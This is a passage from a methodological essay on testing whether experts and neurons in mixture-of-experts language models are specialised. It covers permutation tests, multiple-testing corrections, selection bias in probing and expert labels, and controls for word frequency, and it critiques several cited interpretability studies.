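An expert can seem to prefer a category by luck, especially if the tester looked at thousands of experts before finding it. A significance test estimates how often luck alone would produce a score at least as high. If a label fails the test, there is no evidence for it yet. Passing is not enough to show that an expert is monosemantic, since the time-word expert would pass easily with a precision of only 20%.

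### The permutation test

A permutation test shuffles the category labels to estimate how strong an association could arise by chance. Suppose a tester has 20 time words and 180 other words, with 50 sentences for each word, and wants to know whether an expert activates more for the time words.

1. For each word, compute the share of its occurrences that the router sends to the expert.
2. Average the shares of the time words and subtract the average share of the other words. Call the difference T.
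3. Pick 20 of the 200 words at random and relabel them as the time words. Every word keeps its own share, and only the labels move.
4. Compute T again with the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are N shuffles, and count those in which T is at least as large as with the real labels. Call this count k.

The p-value is then

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

If 12 of 9,999 shuffles match or beat the real labels, p = 13/10,000 = 0.0013.

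Adding 1 to each count treats the real labelling as one of the arrangements. If the category is unrelated to the responses, the real T is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 values, so the probability that at most k shuffles match or beat it is (k + 1)/(N + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the formula is exact under certain conditions, including that no two shuffles give equivalent arrangements.

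Many programs compute k/N instead, but Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this is too lenient. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, a score passes under k/N if at most one shuffle matches or exceeds it. This happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5%, almost double the intended rate.

Short word lists also limit how small the p-value can be. With three time words and three other words, the labels can be arranged in only 20 ways, so p can't fall below 1/20 = 0.05, however many shuffles the tester runs. With ten of each, there are 184,756 arrangements, so p can be much smaller.

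A low p-value doesn't establish why the expert responds more to time words. If the time words are more common than the other words and the expert responds more to common words, the real labels will still score higher than the shuffled ones.

### Shuffling words instead of sentences

Shuffling the labels of individual sentences gives much smaller p-values, but they are wrong. Suppose a tester has ten time words and ten other words, with 1,000 sentences for each word. The router either always or never sends a given word to the expert under test, much as OLMoE's router did with "Sunday". The expert receives three of the time words and one of the others.

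If the tester shuffles by sentence, about 2,000 of the 10,000 sentences labelled "time" will reach the expert in a typical shuffle, with a standard deviation of 28. The real number is 3,000, which is 35 standard deviations higher. No shuffle will reach 3,000, so 9,999 shuffles give p = 0.0001.

If the tester shuffles by word, the p-value is the probability that at least three of the expert's four words would be time words by chance. Of the 4,845 ways to choose four words out of 20, 1,410 include three or four time words. This gives a p-value of 0.29, so the data provide no real evidence of a preference.

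Shuffling by sentence goes wrong because it scatters the 1,000 occurrences of "Sunday" across both categories, whereas in the real data they all belong to one category and are all routed the same way. Phipson and Smyth note that permutation tests assume independent observations, and these occurrences are not independent.

Psychologists made the same mistake when they compared people's responses to two lists of words. In 1973 Herbert Clark called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers treated their words as a fixed set but drew conclusions about whole categories of words. To generalise, they needed to treat the words as a sample, as they did the participants. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among participants, or only among words, gave false positives at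 least ten times as often as intended.

Even word types may be too small a unit. "Monday", "Mondays" and "monday" will probably go to the same experts, so the tester should move them together as one family. The sentences should come from different documents, because words in the same document share a topic.

### Thousands of tests at once

A model with 64 layers of 128 experts has 8,192 experts. Testing each one for ten categories takes 81,920 tests. Even if no expert is associated with any category, about 4,096 of the tests (5%) will give a p-value below 0.05.

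*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number, and so found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect with BERT, an early language model, with all of its weights set at random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. According to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests.

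The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 81,920 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/81,920, or about 6 in 10 million. This keeps the probability of even one false positive in the whole study at 5% or less. With 1,000 shuffles, the p-value can't be below 1/1,001, or about 0.001, so no expert could pass, however strong its preference. The tester would need at least 1,638,399 shuffles.

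The formula k/N makes this problem much worse, although it seems to solve it. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have k = 0, and k/N will give them p-values of exactly zero, which survive any correction. The study of experts would have about 82 such false discoveries.

A better solution is to apply each shuffle of the labels to all experts and record the highest score that any expert reaches for any category. After 999 shuffles, the tester accepts a score only if fewer than 5% of these maxima match or exceed it. This limits the probability of any false positive to about 5% without requiring 1.6 million shuffles. Experts that receive few tokens have erratic scores and would otherwise produce most of the maxima, so the tester should make the scores comparable before recording the maxima, by subtracting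 each expert's average score across the shuffles and dividing by its spread.

Stricter tests can remove a large share of apparent findings. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports tests of 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data. About 40 gave positive results, roughly 27 of these survived the main comparison with chance, and fewer than 15 survived a stricter check, which the paper calls a max-null audit.

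#### Allowing a known share of errors

A tester who wants a list of promising experts may accept a few false ones. Controlling the false-discovery rate limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

p_i ≤ q · i / m

where q is the acceptable share, such as 5%. It accepts the i smallest p-values. With 81,920 tests and 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and at least 1,639 tests must reach it before the procedure accepts any of them. If 2,000 tests do, it accepts all 2,000. Luck alone would have produced about 82 of these, or 4%.

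The basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. Experts in the same layer compete for tokens, so some of their scores move in opposite directions. A stricter version of the procedure allows any kind of dependence but divides q by about 12 for this number of tests.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies false-discovery control to sparse autoencoders, which are trained to represent a model's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. The method gives each feature a synthetic copy, or knockoff, that mimics its statistical relationships with the other features but carries no extra information about the label. A real feature should predict the label better than its copy does. The method guarantees that at most 10% of discoveries are false on average over many repetitions of the study. The paper slightly overstates this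 when it suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries are false, because any single list can contain more errors. The guarantee also doesn't identify which discoveries are false.

#### Calculating the p-value exactly

For yes-or-no responses, the tester can calculate the result of all possible shuffles with a formula, known as Fisher's exact test. Suppose that an expert receives 10 of the 200 words, s of which are time words. There are 20 time words altogether, so the probability of getting at least s of them by chance is

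p = Σ C(20, j) · C(180, 10 − j) / C(200, 10), summed over j from s to 10

By chance, an average of one of the ten words would be a time word. If seven are, p is about 3.4 in a million, which fails the Bonferroni threshold for 81,920 tests, but if eight are, p drops to about 0.09 in a million, which passes.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of neurons in models for tabular data, gives a formula for graded responses. It computes the mutual information between each neuron and each concept, and then finds the share of neurons that score at least as high for that concept. The negative logarithm of this share is the neuron's surprisal for the concept. A neuron's selectivity for one concept, s, is that concept's part of the neuron's total surprisal over all C concepts. If no neuron prefers any concept,

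p = (1 − s)^(C − 1)

With ten concepts, a neuron with half of its surprisal on one concept has a p-value of 0.5⁹, or 0.002. To pass the Bonferroni threshold for 81,920 tests, it would need about 80% of its surprisal on one concept. The formula assumes that a neuron's surprisals for different concepts are independent, so it doesn't suit lists with overlapping concepts, such as "noun" and "proper noun".

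### Why small samples look specialised

Mutual information and Jensen-Shannon divergence can't be negative, so sampling error can only raise a score whose true value is zero. Suppose ten categories are equally common in a layer and an expert receives five tokens at random. These tokens can cover at most five categories, so the expert's distribution can't match the layer's. Its divergence will be at least 0.31, even though the expert has no preference.

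The error shrinks with the number of tokens and grows with the number of categories. For a random expert with n tokens in c categories, the expected divergence is roughly

0.18 · (c − 1) / n

as long as n is large enough for most categories to appear several times. With 50,000 tokens, this is practically zero for ten categories but about 0.02 for 5,000. Mutual information has the same problem. In a table of 64 experts and ten categories, filled at random with 10,000 tokens, it comes to about 0.04 bits on average.

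Herbst and colleagues corrected for this with a random-expert baseline. They clustered OLMoE's vocabulary by the vectors the model uses to score next tokens, then measured how far each expert's distribution over the clusters diverged from its layer's average. For an expert that received n tokens, they simulated experts that each drew n tokens at random from the layer's average distribution. They subtracted the simulated experts' average divergence from the real expert's divergence.

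After the subtraction, an expert with no preference scores zero on average but often scores above zero. To get a p-value, the tester has to count how many simulated experts score at least as high as the real one. The simulation also treats tokens as independent. Real tokens come in runs from the same document, so the score of a real expert with no preference for any cluster would vary more than that of a simulated one.

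Herbst and colleagues divided the vocabulary into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. In late layers, the divergence of the tokens that experts promote was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. For one expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, it rose from 0.049 to 0.349. They conclude that experts in late layers perform narrow tasks and don't cover broad subjects. But part of the rise would occur even without sampling error, because merging clusters can only lower a divergence or leave it unchanged. Finer clusters therefore tend to give higher scores for any expert that differs from the average. The low score with 10 clusters is better evidence for their conclusion, but only if those clusters correspond to broad subjects, and at least one of them instead consists of word stems such as "analys" and "correl".

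### Scoring the winner again

Picking the best of many components inflates its score. Each measured score is the true score plus an error, and the highest is likely to have a large positive error. If 1,024 experts all have a true score of 0.80 and the standard error is 0.03, the best will appear to score about 0.90 but will score about 0.80 on new data.

The remedy is to score the winning component again on data not used to choose it, so that the score is independent of the choice. The tester splits the words, rather than the sentences, into three sets, trains on the first, picks the best component using the second and reports that component's score on the third.

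### Probing a few neurons at a time

K-sparse probing, the main method for finding neurons that match a concept, involves this kind of selection. A probing classifier is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, and a k-sparse one can use at most k neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used k-sparse probing to look for more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

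A simple way to pick the neurons is to compute each neuron's mean activation with and without the concept and to keep the k neurons with the largest difference. The tester then fits the classifier and computes its F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If F1 is high with one neuron and hardly rises with more, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept. If it rises steeply, the model may have spread the concept over many neurons. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that the concept may also be a combination of narrower concepts. A model can have a monosemantic neuron for each sport and still need several of them to detect "athlete".

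A neuron can have a high F1 for a category without being monosemantic. For each of 21 two-word terms, such as "prime factors", Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the term but not to either word in other pairs. Many neurons separated the term from the other pairs almost perfectly, but they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases in a wider sample of text. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to lower the score. Gurnee and colleagues found several neurons that seemed monosemantic, such as one for French text, but they did not think their methods could prove it.

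### Are neurons inside experts cleaner?

Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing to compare six mixture-of-experts models with six dense models, which run the whole feed-forward layer for every token. They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX elements, 20 program code elements and 10 surface properties, such as whether a token contains a digit.

The researchers collected 5,000 tokens per concept, half of them positive examples. The probe for a dense layer could use all 5,000, while the probe for an expert used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. They trained each probe on 75% of its tokens and measured its F1 on the other 25%. They reported the best layer of each dense model and the best expert of each mixture-of-experts model for every concept and for values of k from 1 to 64.

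The best experts often came close to their highest F1 with a single neuron (k = 1). Dense models scored lower, and the gap was widest at k = 1. OLMoE outscored OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models that run a smaller share of their experts also scored higher. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, which runs only a few of a model's experts, leads single neurons to represent single concepts.

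This result covers at most 58 of the 1,048,576 neurons in OLMoE's experts, because the test at k = 1 uses only the best neuron for each concept. Some of the concepts are also close to single words, such as the code concepts for null values, Booleans and asynchronous functions, which the researchers located with text-matching rules. The positive examples for such a concept may be thousands of copies of a few words, so a neuron that responds to one spelling could get a high score.

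#### More candidates and fewer tokens

The mixtures of experts also have more chances to score well by luck in this comparison. The figures for test tokens below are based on each expert receiving an equal share.

| Mixture of experts | Experts per token | Experts to choose from | Test tokens per expert | Dense model | Layers to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 312 | Pythia-12B | 36 |
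| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 156 | OLMo-1B | 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 78 | Qwen3-4B | 36 |

Each dense layer has 1,250 test tokens, so its score is more precise than an expert's. Suppose every layer of OLMo-1B and every expert in OLMoE has a true score of 0.80. If we treat F1 roughly as a share of correct answers, the standard error is about 0.01 for a layer and 0.03 for an expert. The best of 16 layers would appear to score 0.82, and the best of 1,024 experts would appear to score 0.90.

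Chance could also contribute to the link between sparse routing and clean neurons. Of the three mixtures in the table, Qwen3-30B-A3B runs the smallest share of its experts, but it also has the most experts to choose from and the fewest test tokens for each. Mixtral runs the largest share, has the fewest experts and the most test tokens for each, and scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B.

#### A high score without a useful neuron

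Filtering by router also changes the balance of the examples. Half of the 5,000 tokens are positive before the filter, but an expert that specialises in the concept receives mostly positive ones. If it receives 30% of the 2,500 positive tokens and 2% of the 2,500 negative ones, it has 750 positive and 50 negative examples, so 94% are positive.

A classifier that ignores the neuron and always answers yes has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positive examples, π. Its score is

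F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Labelling every token positive gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the tokens are positive and 0.97 when 95% are. An expert can therefore get a nearly perfect score from a neuron with no information about the concept, as long as the router sends that expert mostly positive tokens. Choosing the expert with the highest F1 favours experts of this kind. Their scores would also hardly rise with k, because they are already close to the maximum, and Herbst and colleagues interpret a flat curve as a sign of monosemantic neurons.

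Herbst and colleagues filtered the tokens deliberately, to measure how an expert represents a concept among the tokens it processes. This is a reasonable thing to measure, since an expert has no effect on tokens it never receives. They acknowledge that the router has already coarsely sorted the tokens, and they describe their scores as an upper bound on how interpretable each kind of model is. They searched every layer of the dense models too. The advantage appeared in all four groups of concepts, and in Mixtral, which had the fewest experts to choose from.

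These points make it plausible that some of the difference is real, but they don't show how much. Herbst and colleagues don't describe, in the main text or appendices, using separate data to choose the best expert, setting a minimum number of tokens per expert, or rebalancing after the filter. If their published code includes these steps, the objections are much weaker.

The comparison would be fairer if the researchers chose the best expert on one set of tokens and scored it on another. They could also replace F1 with informedness, which is zero for a classifier that always answers yes. Gurnee and colleagues checked their F1 scores against the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also doesn't reward constant answers, and got largely the same results. But their tokens had not passed through a router, so the choice of measure may still matter for experts.

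The researchers could equalise the number of candidates by splitting each dense layer into 64 random groups of neurons. They could then test each group on as few tokens as an expert receives, with the same share of positive examples. A permutation test would also help if it shuffled the labels among each expert's own tokens and chose the best expert again after every shuffle. An expert with 95% positive tokens would reach about 0.97 even with shuffled labels, so the same score with the real labels would be weak evidence for its category assignment.

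### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether one sentence can describe a whole expert, using all experts in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they kept the 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, in which its weighted output was largest. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read 20 of these and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. The same model then judged whether the label fitted ten other top passages from the same expert and ten from other experts in the layer. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and many in Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeded 0.9.

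The new passages do test the label, but they come from the same extreme end of the expert's behaviour. Two million tokens make 62,500 passages, so the top 40 are the highest 0.06%. With only 20 judgements per expert, the standard error is about 0.09, so an expert that scores 0.8 could easily score 0.65 or 0.95 on another 20 passages. For comparison, always answering yes would score 0.67.

Wrong labels can also get high scores. One OLMoE expert has the label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with an F1 of 0.88. Herbst and colleagues examined this expert more closely and concluded that it detects letter patterns inside names and transliterated words. One of its top passages is about the website GuruFocus.com. Another OLMoE expert, whose label concerns the rules of role-playing games, scored 0.82. The router mostly sends it common words such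 as "and" and "of", while its strongest outputs promote terms such as "raid" and "spell". The label may describe the expert's strongest outputs well, but role-playing games are too rare in text to account for most of the tokens it processes, unless it processes exceptionally few.

The researchers also published five failures. One expert was labeled as completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages. But the expert also continued "j" with "ungle" and "N" with "issen", and the label fitted only three of the ten new passages. Lasy and colleagues studied routing and found many unrelated topics in single experts, which these labels would not reveal.

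#### The trigger-target test

Herbst and colleagues tested whether experts with these labels affect the output. They picked ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers and had Gemini write 20 new sentences for each expert from its label alone, which they checked by hand. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They estimated how much each expert in the layer raised the target word's score and ranked the experts by this estimate.

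In most cases, the expert with the matching label ranked first or among the top eight. On 80% of the sentences written for other experts, the router did not select that expert. These results are better evidence than the scores on top passages because the sentences were new and written only from the labels.

This result is weaker than it looks, though. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so an expert that runs at all will usually be among the top eight, whatever it contributes. An expert with an average load and no speciality would still be absent from 56/64, or 87.5%, of tokens. The 80% therefore doesn't show that the experts avoid unrelated text. The evidence is how much more often the router selected them for the matching sentences. Its strength depends mainly on the number of experts (30) rather than the number of sentences, because 20 sentences written from the same label are no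 more independent than 20 occurrences of the same word.

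## Controlling for word frequency

An expert's preference for a category of words can pass every test against chance and still have nothing to do with the category, because word frequency often differs between categories. Grammatical words are common, medical terms are rare, and irregular verbs tend to be more common than regular ones. An expert that responds only to word frequency will therefore look like a grammar expert or a medicine expert, depending on the word lists.

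### How frequency imitates a category

A few words make up most of any text. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) estimate in *TIDE* that the most common 1% of tokens make up about 80% of text. The most common words are function words such as "the" and "of", which mark grammatical structure. Content words such as "hedgehog" convey the subject matter, and most of them are rare.

Common words also get more training. The model looks up a vector for each token it reads, and a training step changes that vector only if the token occurs in the batch of text for that step. Over τ steps with B tokens each, a token that makes up a share f of the text receives an expected

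N = τ · (1 − (1 − f)^B)

updates. Jaiswal and colleagues applied this to 200 billion tokens of training in batches of 16,384. A token that occurs about eight times in a billion gets roughly 1,660 updates. For the commonest tokens, at 0.83% of the text, they give 1.66 billion, but that is the number of occurrences. Training of this length has only about 12.2 million steps, so no vector can receive more updates than that. Even so, the common token gets more than 7,000 times as many as the rare one.

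This difference affects how models represent words. In a model with a billion parameters, Jaiswal and colleagues found that the vectors of common tokens were longer than those of rare ones. *FRAGE* (2018) reported that over 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, but it counted 80% of the vocabulary as rare, so chance would give about 80%. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) give better evidence in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*. They followed the vectors of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B through training. Similarities of meaning and grammar settled after about 15% of training, but the distances between words matched their differences in frequency rank more and more closely until the end. A router is a linear map of the hidden state, so if hidden states vary with frequency, the router can separate common words from rare ones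 without using their meaning.

Tokenizers also treat frequent and rare words differently. The usual method builds its vocabulary by merging character sequences that often occur together. As a result, it "keeps the most frequent words intact while splitting the rare ones", a description that *Assessing the Importance of Frequency versus Compositionality for Subword-based Tokenization in NMT* (2023) quotes from earlier work. An expert that handles word fragments will therefore receive a large share of any category with many rare words. Someone testing it with a list of diseases might mistake it for a medical expert.

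Word frequency also affects load balancing, which spreads tokens evenly across experts during training. *CRAFT* (2026) attributes overloaded and underused experts to the uneven frequencies of tokens, and *Latent Prototype Routing* (2025) argues that routing purely by similarity would overload some experts because groups of similar tokens differ greatly in size. Balancing methods count tokens, so a word that makes up 5% of the text counts as much as 5,000 words that make up 0.001% each. One expert may reach its share with a handful of very common words and another with thousands of rare ones. Because the most common words are mostly grammatical, such as "the" and "of", the first expert will look like a specialist in grammar even if the router has only divided up the load.

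Lasy and colleagues describe a related effect of balancing, which occurs when a training batch covers only a few subjects. Spreading the batch's tokens evenly then sends tokens from the same subject to different experts. Each expert ends up with parts of many subjects, and its tokens may instead share a property that cuts across subjects, such as frequency.

#### Neurons that track frequency

Some neurons affect the output according to token frequency. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found such neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, whose training text is public. They counted how often each token i occurs in that text, converted the counts to probabilities p_i, and defined a frequency direction in the space of output scores:

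v_i = log p_i − (average of log p over the vocabulary)

A neuron that pushes the scores along this direction raises each token's score according to the token's log frequency. To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured how much the model's error changed. They then repeated the measurement while holding the scores constant along the frequency direction. This removed much of the effect for the neurons they call token frequency neurons.

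One of these neurons suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. A tester who looked only at its most promoted tokens would see a list of unusual words and might name the neuron after something some of them share. To check a label based on promoted words, the tester can remove the output's component along v and see whether the same words still rank highest.

Later studies looked for neurons with an unusually strong influence on the prediction of rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, found that these neurons tend to be active together. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) concludes that models spread the handling of rare tokens over many neurons and have no separate module for it. Such a neuron might have a single meaning, but that meaning would be rarity rather than the category being tested.

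### An expert that sorts by frequency alone

Suppose that an expert receives 30% of frequent tokens and 2% of rare ones, whatever their category. A tester compares 100 function words with 100 content words, using the same number of sentences for each. Of the function words, 90% are frequent, compared with 20% of the content words. The expert receives

function words: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2% = 27.2%

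content words: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%

It appears to prefer function words by a factor of 3.6. The difference is about ten standard deviations above what shuffling the labels by word would give, so the result is not due to luck. But the preference vanishes when the tester compares words of similar frequency:

| | Function words | Content words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 27.2% | 7.6% | 3.6 |
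| Frequent words only | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Rare words only | 2% | 2% | 1 |

The most informative words are rare function words, such as "notwithstanding", and frequent content words, such as "people". A grammar expert would receive the rare function words but not the frequent content words, and this expert does the reverse. Only 30 of the 200 words are of these two kinds, so a tester who chose the lists without considering frequency would have little evidence about whether the expert responds to grammar or to frequency.

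### Correcting for the base rate

The simplest correction is to report enrichment, which adjusts for the category's base rate. This prevents a category from standing out just because it is common in the text, but it does not correct for the frequency of individual words. In the example, function words make up half of the list and 78% of what the expert receives, so the enrichment is 1.6 even though the expert does not respond to grammar.

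Some studies compare routing only with an even spread across experts. For each part of speech, *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) computed the share of tokens that went to the experts used most for it. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, these experts received 84.5% of punctuation, compared with 12.5% under an even spread. But a few marks, such as the comma and the full stop, account for most punctuation. If the router sends each of them to a fixed pair of experts, the figure will be high even if nothing in the model represents punctuation as a category. A router that ignored its input would be expected to spread tokens evenly, so almost any consistent behaviour will produce a higher figure.

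Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, used a better baseline. They fed six models nine kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code, and selected the neurons that contributed most to the output for each kind. For the neurons selected for only one kind, they computed

F = (the kind's share of the selected neurons in an expert) / (its share of all selected neurons in the layer)

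An expert that the model uses heavily for everything can't have F above 1 for every kind of text, so heavy use alone doesn't produce enrichment. Experts with a high F for one kind of text also tended to receive more of that kind's tokens in new text, with a median correlation between 0.37 and 0.67, depending on the model. When Zhou and colleagues divided each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert had received, the median fell to between 0.16 and 0.38. Uneven use of experts may therefore explain part of the original correlation, but some of it remained in every model.

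How often an expert runs differs from how common its words are. Zhou and colleagues also repeated their comparison using only words that occur in all nine kinds of text, and most of the difference between kinds remained. This is a strong control for frequency because the words are identical. It works only for categories that describe a text, such as medicine or code, because a category of words, such as function words, shares no words with the group it is compared against.

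### Comparing words within frequency bands

For such categories, the tester can sort the words into bands by frequency and compare the categories within each band. Researchers usually measure frequency on the Zipf scale:

Zipf value = log₁₀ (occurrences per billion words)

On the Zipf scale, a word that occurs once in a million words has a value of 3, and each additional point means a word is ten times as common. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test of grammatical knowledge, uses this scale to build sentences from words in three separate frequency bands, with 67,000 pairs of sentences for each band. It varies only the nouns, verbs and adjectives.

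To combine the bands, the tester computes the difference between the categories in each band and averages these differences, weighting each band by its number of words. To test significance, the tester shuffles the labels by word within each band, so every shuffled category has the same frequency mix as the real one. In the example above, the average difference is zero, and the shuffled labels give differences as large as the real labels do.

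Wide bands only partly control for frequency. If "the" makes up 5% of a text and a noun makes up 0.01%, their Zipf values are 7.7 and 5. A tester with only two bands would put both words in the upper one, though "the" is 500 times as common. Function words would still be more frequent than content words within that band, so the expert could seem to specialize in them. Narrower bands reduce the difference but contain fewer words, and some will contain words from only one category and so can't be used in the comparison.

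#### What to count

The bands are only as accurate as the word counts used to make them. Ideally, the counts come from the model's own training text, but this text is often not public or is too large to count. Papadimitriou and Prince used counts from C4, the collection of web pages, for both of their models, although Pythia was trained on a different collection. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Greek word forms, uses counts from film subtitles. Subtitles contain a lot of conversation, so they would probably understate how often "cookies" or "copyright" appear in the training text of a model trained on web pages. If the errors differ between categories, words with equal counts will not be equally frequent in the training text.

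The tester also has to decide what counts as the same word. *FreqBLiMP* counts "walk", "walks" and "walked" separately. Other studies count the lemma, the dictionary form that covers all three. The choice can matter a great deal for irregular verbs. The lemma "awake" may fall into a different frequency band from "awoke", the form the model receives as input.

Neither count is exactly right, because the model processes tokens, not words. If the tokenizer splits "chrysanthemum" into four pieces, the last might be "mum", which is also a common word. "Chrysanthemum" would then be in the rare band even though the router receives a frequent token. The tester can avoid this by using only single-token words, but then rare words will be underrepresented. Alternatively, the tester can band each token by its own frequency and record whether it is a whole word, the start of a word or a later fragment.

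### Matched pairs

The tester can also pair each word in the category with an outside word of nearly the same frequency, instead of using bands. Linguists and psychologists often do this. *Quantifying Cognitive Factors in Lexical Decline* (2021), a study of why words fall out of use, paired each declining word with a stable one of the same part of speech and of similar frequency and length. Matching on length makes sense for language models too, because longer words are rarer and tokenizers split them more often. The tester can match part of speech only when it isn't the category under test.

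For each pair, the tester measures the share of each word's occurrences that reach the expert, then subtracts the outside word's share from the category word's share. The score, D, is the average of these differences. To test D against chance, the tester randomly swaps the labels within each pair and recomputes it. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ possible arrangements, so five pairs can't give a p-value below 1/32, or about 0.03. With the 15 pairs that Ternovtsii and Bilak used for function and content words, the p-value can be as low as about 0.00003.

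Pairing controls frequency more tightly than bands do, but it leaves out words that have no match. The example has 90 frequent function words but only 20 frequent content words, and ten rare function words but 80 rare content words. The tester therefore gets 20 frequent pairs and ten rare ones, and 70 of the 100 function words drop out. In real text, the dropped words would include "the", "of" and "and", because no content word is common enough to match them. These dropped words would also make up most of the function words that the expert receives.

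The pairs that remain match unusually rare function words, such as "beneath", with fairly common nouns, or the most common nouns with moderately common function words. If the expert responds differently to the function words and the nouns in these pairs, that is good evidence that frequency is not the whole explanation, but the difference may not be the same size for the words left out. If it responds the same way to both, it might still distinguish the most common function words from all other words.

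A stricter frequency match leaves out more words. *Where New Words Are Born* (2020) compared new words with established ones of similar frequency and length. It used one set of control words whose frequency had stayed stable over 18 decades and a second set without that requirement. Using both sets shows whether the result depends on the requirement. Someone testing an expert could likewise run one analysis on pairs of words whose frequencies differ by less than 10% and another on pairs that differ by less than a factor of two, and report how many words each rule leaves out.

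### Regression and conditional mutual information

Regression uses all the words and can handle several confounds at once. For each word w, let s_w be the share of its occurrences that reach the expert, let c_w be 1 for words in the category and 0 for others, and let f_w be the word's frequency. The tester fits

s_w = a + b · c_w + g · log f_w + error

and b estimates how much more of a category word the expert receives than of an outside word with the same frequency. Word length and the number of tokens can enter as further terms. *Measuring Meaning Composition in the Human Brain with Composition Scores* (2024) used this approach on brain activity, with the log frequency of each word alongside three measures of sentence structure, and showed how strongly these controls correlated with one another.

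The regression is less informative when category and frequency are strongly correlated. If their correlation is r, the standard error of b is 1/√(1 − r²) times as large as it would be with uncorrelated data. At r = 0.9 the factor is 2.3, so the tester needs about five times as many words for the same precision. If frequent content words and rare function words are both very scarce, the estimate relies on extending the fitted line to combinations that hardly occur.

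The relationship between word frequency and routing may also not be a straight line. Suppose the function words in the example have Zipf values of 3, 5 and 7 in the proportions 10%, 45% and 45%, while 80% of the content words have a value of 3 and 20% have a value of 5. The expert receives 2% of words at 3 and 30% at 5 and 7, whatever their category, so the true value of b is zero. A straight line can't fit this step, and part of the frequency effect it misses is included in b, which comes out at 3.4 percentage points. If the tester replaces the line with a separate term for each frequency value, b falls to zero.

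Conditional mutual information doesn't assume a line. It measures how much the routing reveals about the category when the frequency band is already known:

I(E; C | F) = Σ p(f) · I(E; C | F = f), summed over the bands f

Here E is the expert, C the category and F the band. In the example, the ordinary mutual information is 0.05 bits and the conditional mutual information is zero. Mutual information is biased upward in small samples, and the bias grows with the number of bands because each band contains only some of the words. The tester can estimate this bias by repeatedly shuffling the labels by word within each band and averaging the resulting scores, then subtract that average from the original score.

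### When frequency is part of the category

All of these controls can also remove a real effect. Function words are common because almost every sentence needs them for its grammar. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the vectors of function words settle earlier in training than those of content words, and that the vectors of frequent words settle earlier than those of rarer ones. They say they can't tell whether frequency or function is responsible, because the two are closely correlated.

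An expert that processes grammar will have trained mostly on common words. It may respond only weakly to "notwithstanding" because it has seldom received that word, and a test within the rare band would count this against it. Suppose an apparent preference of 3.6 falls to 2 after the tester controls for frequency. The lost part could be a frequency effect unrelated to grammar, or it could be a consequence of how grammar works. If the preference falls to 1, as in the example, no evidence for the category remains. Reporting the score before and after the control shows readers how much controlling for frequency changes the result.

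If an expert uses word frequency to find function words, it would also respond to frequent nouns. This contradicts the claim that it is monosemantic for function words, but not the claim that it is useful for finding them in ordinary text.

### A case with some of these controls

*A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi, 2026) tests whether routing follows linguistic categories in a small English-German model and tries to rule out word frequency as the explanation. The model has 86.4 million parameters. Four of its eight layers have eight experts each, three of which process each token. The main version was trained on English alone at first, with German added from the ninth of 16 passes. A second version was trained on 80% English and 20% German throughout.

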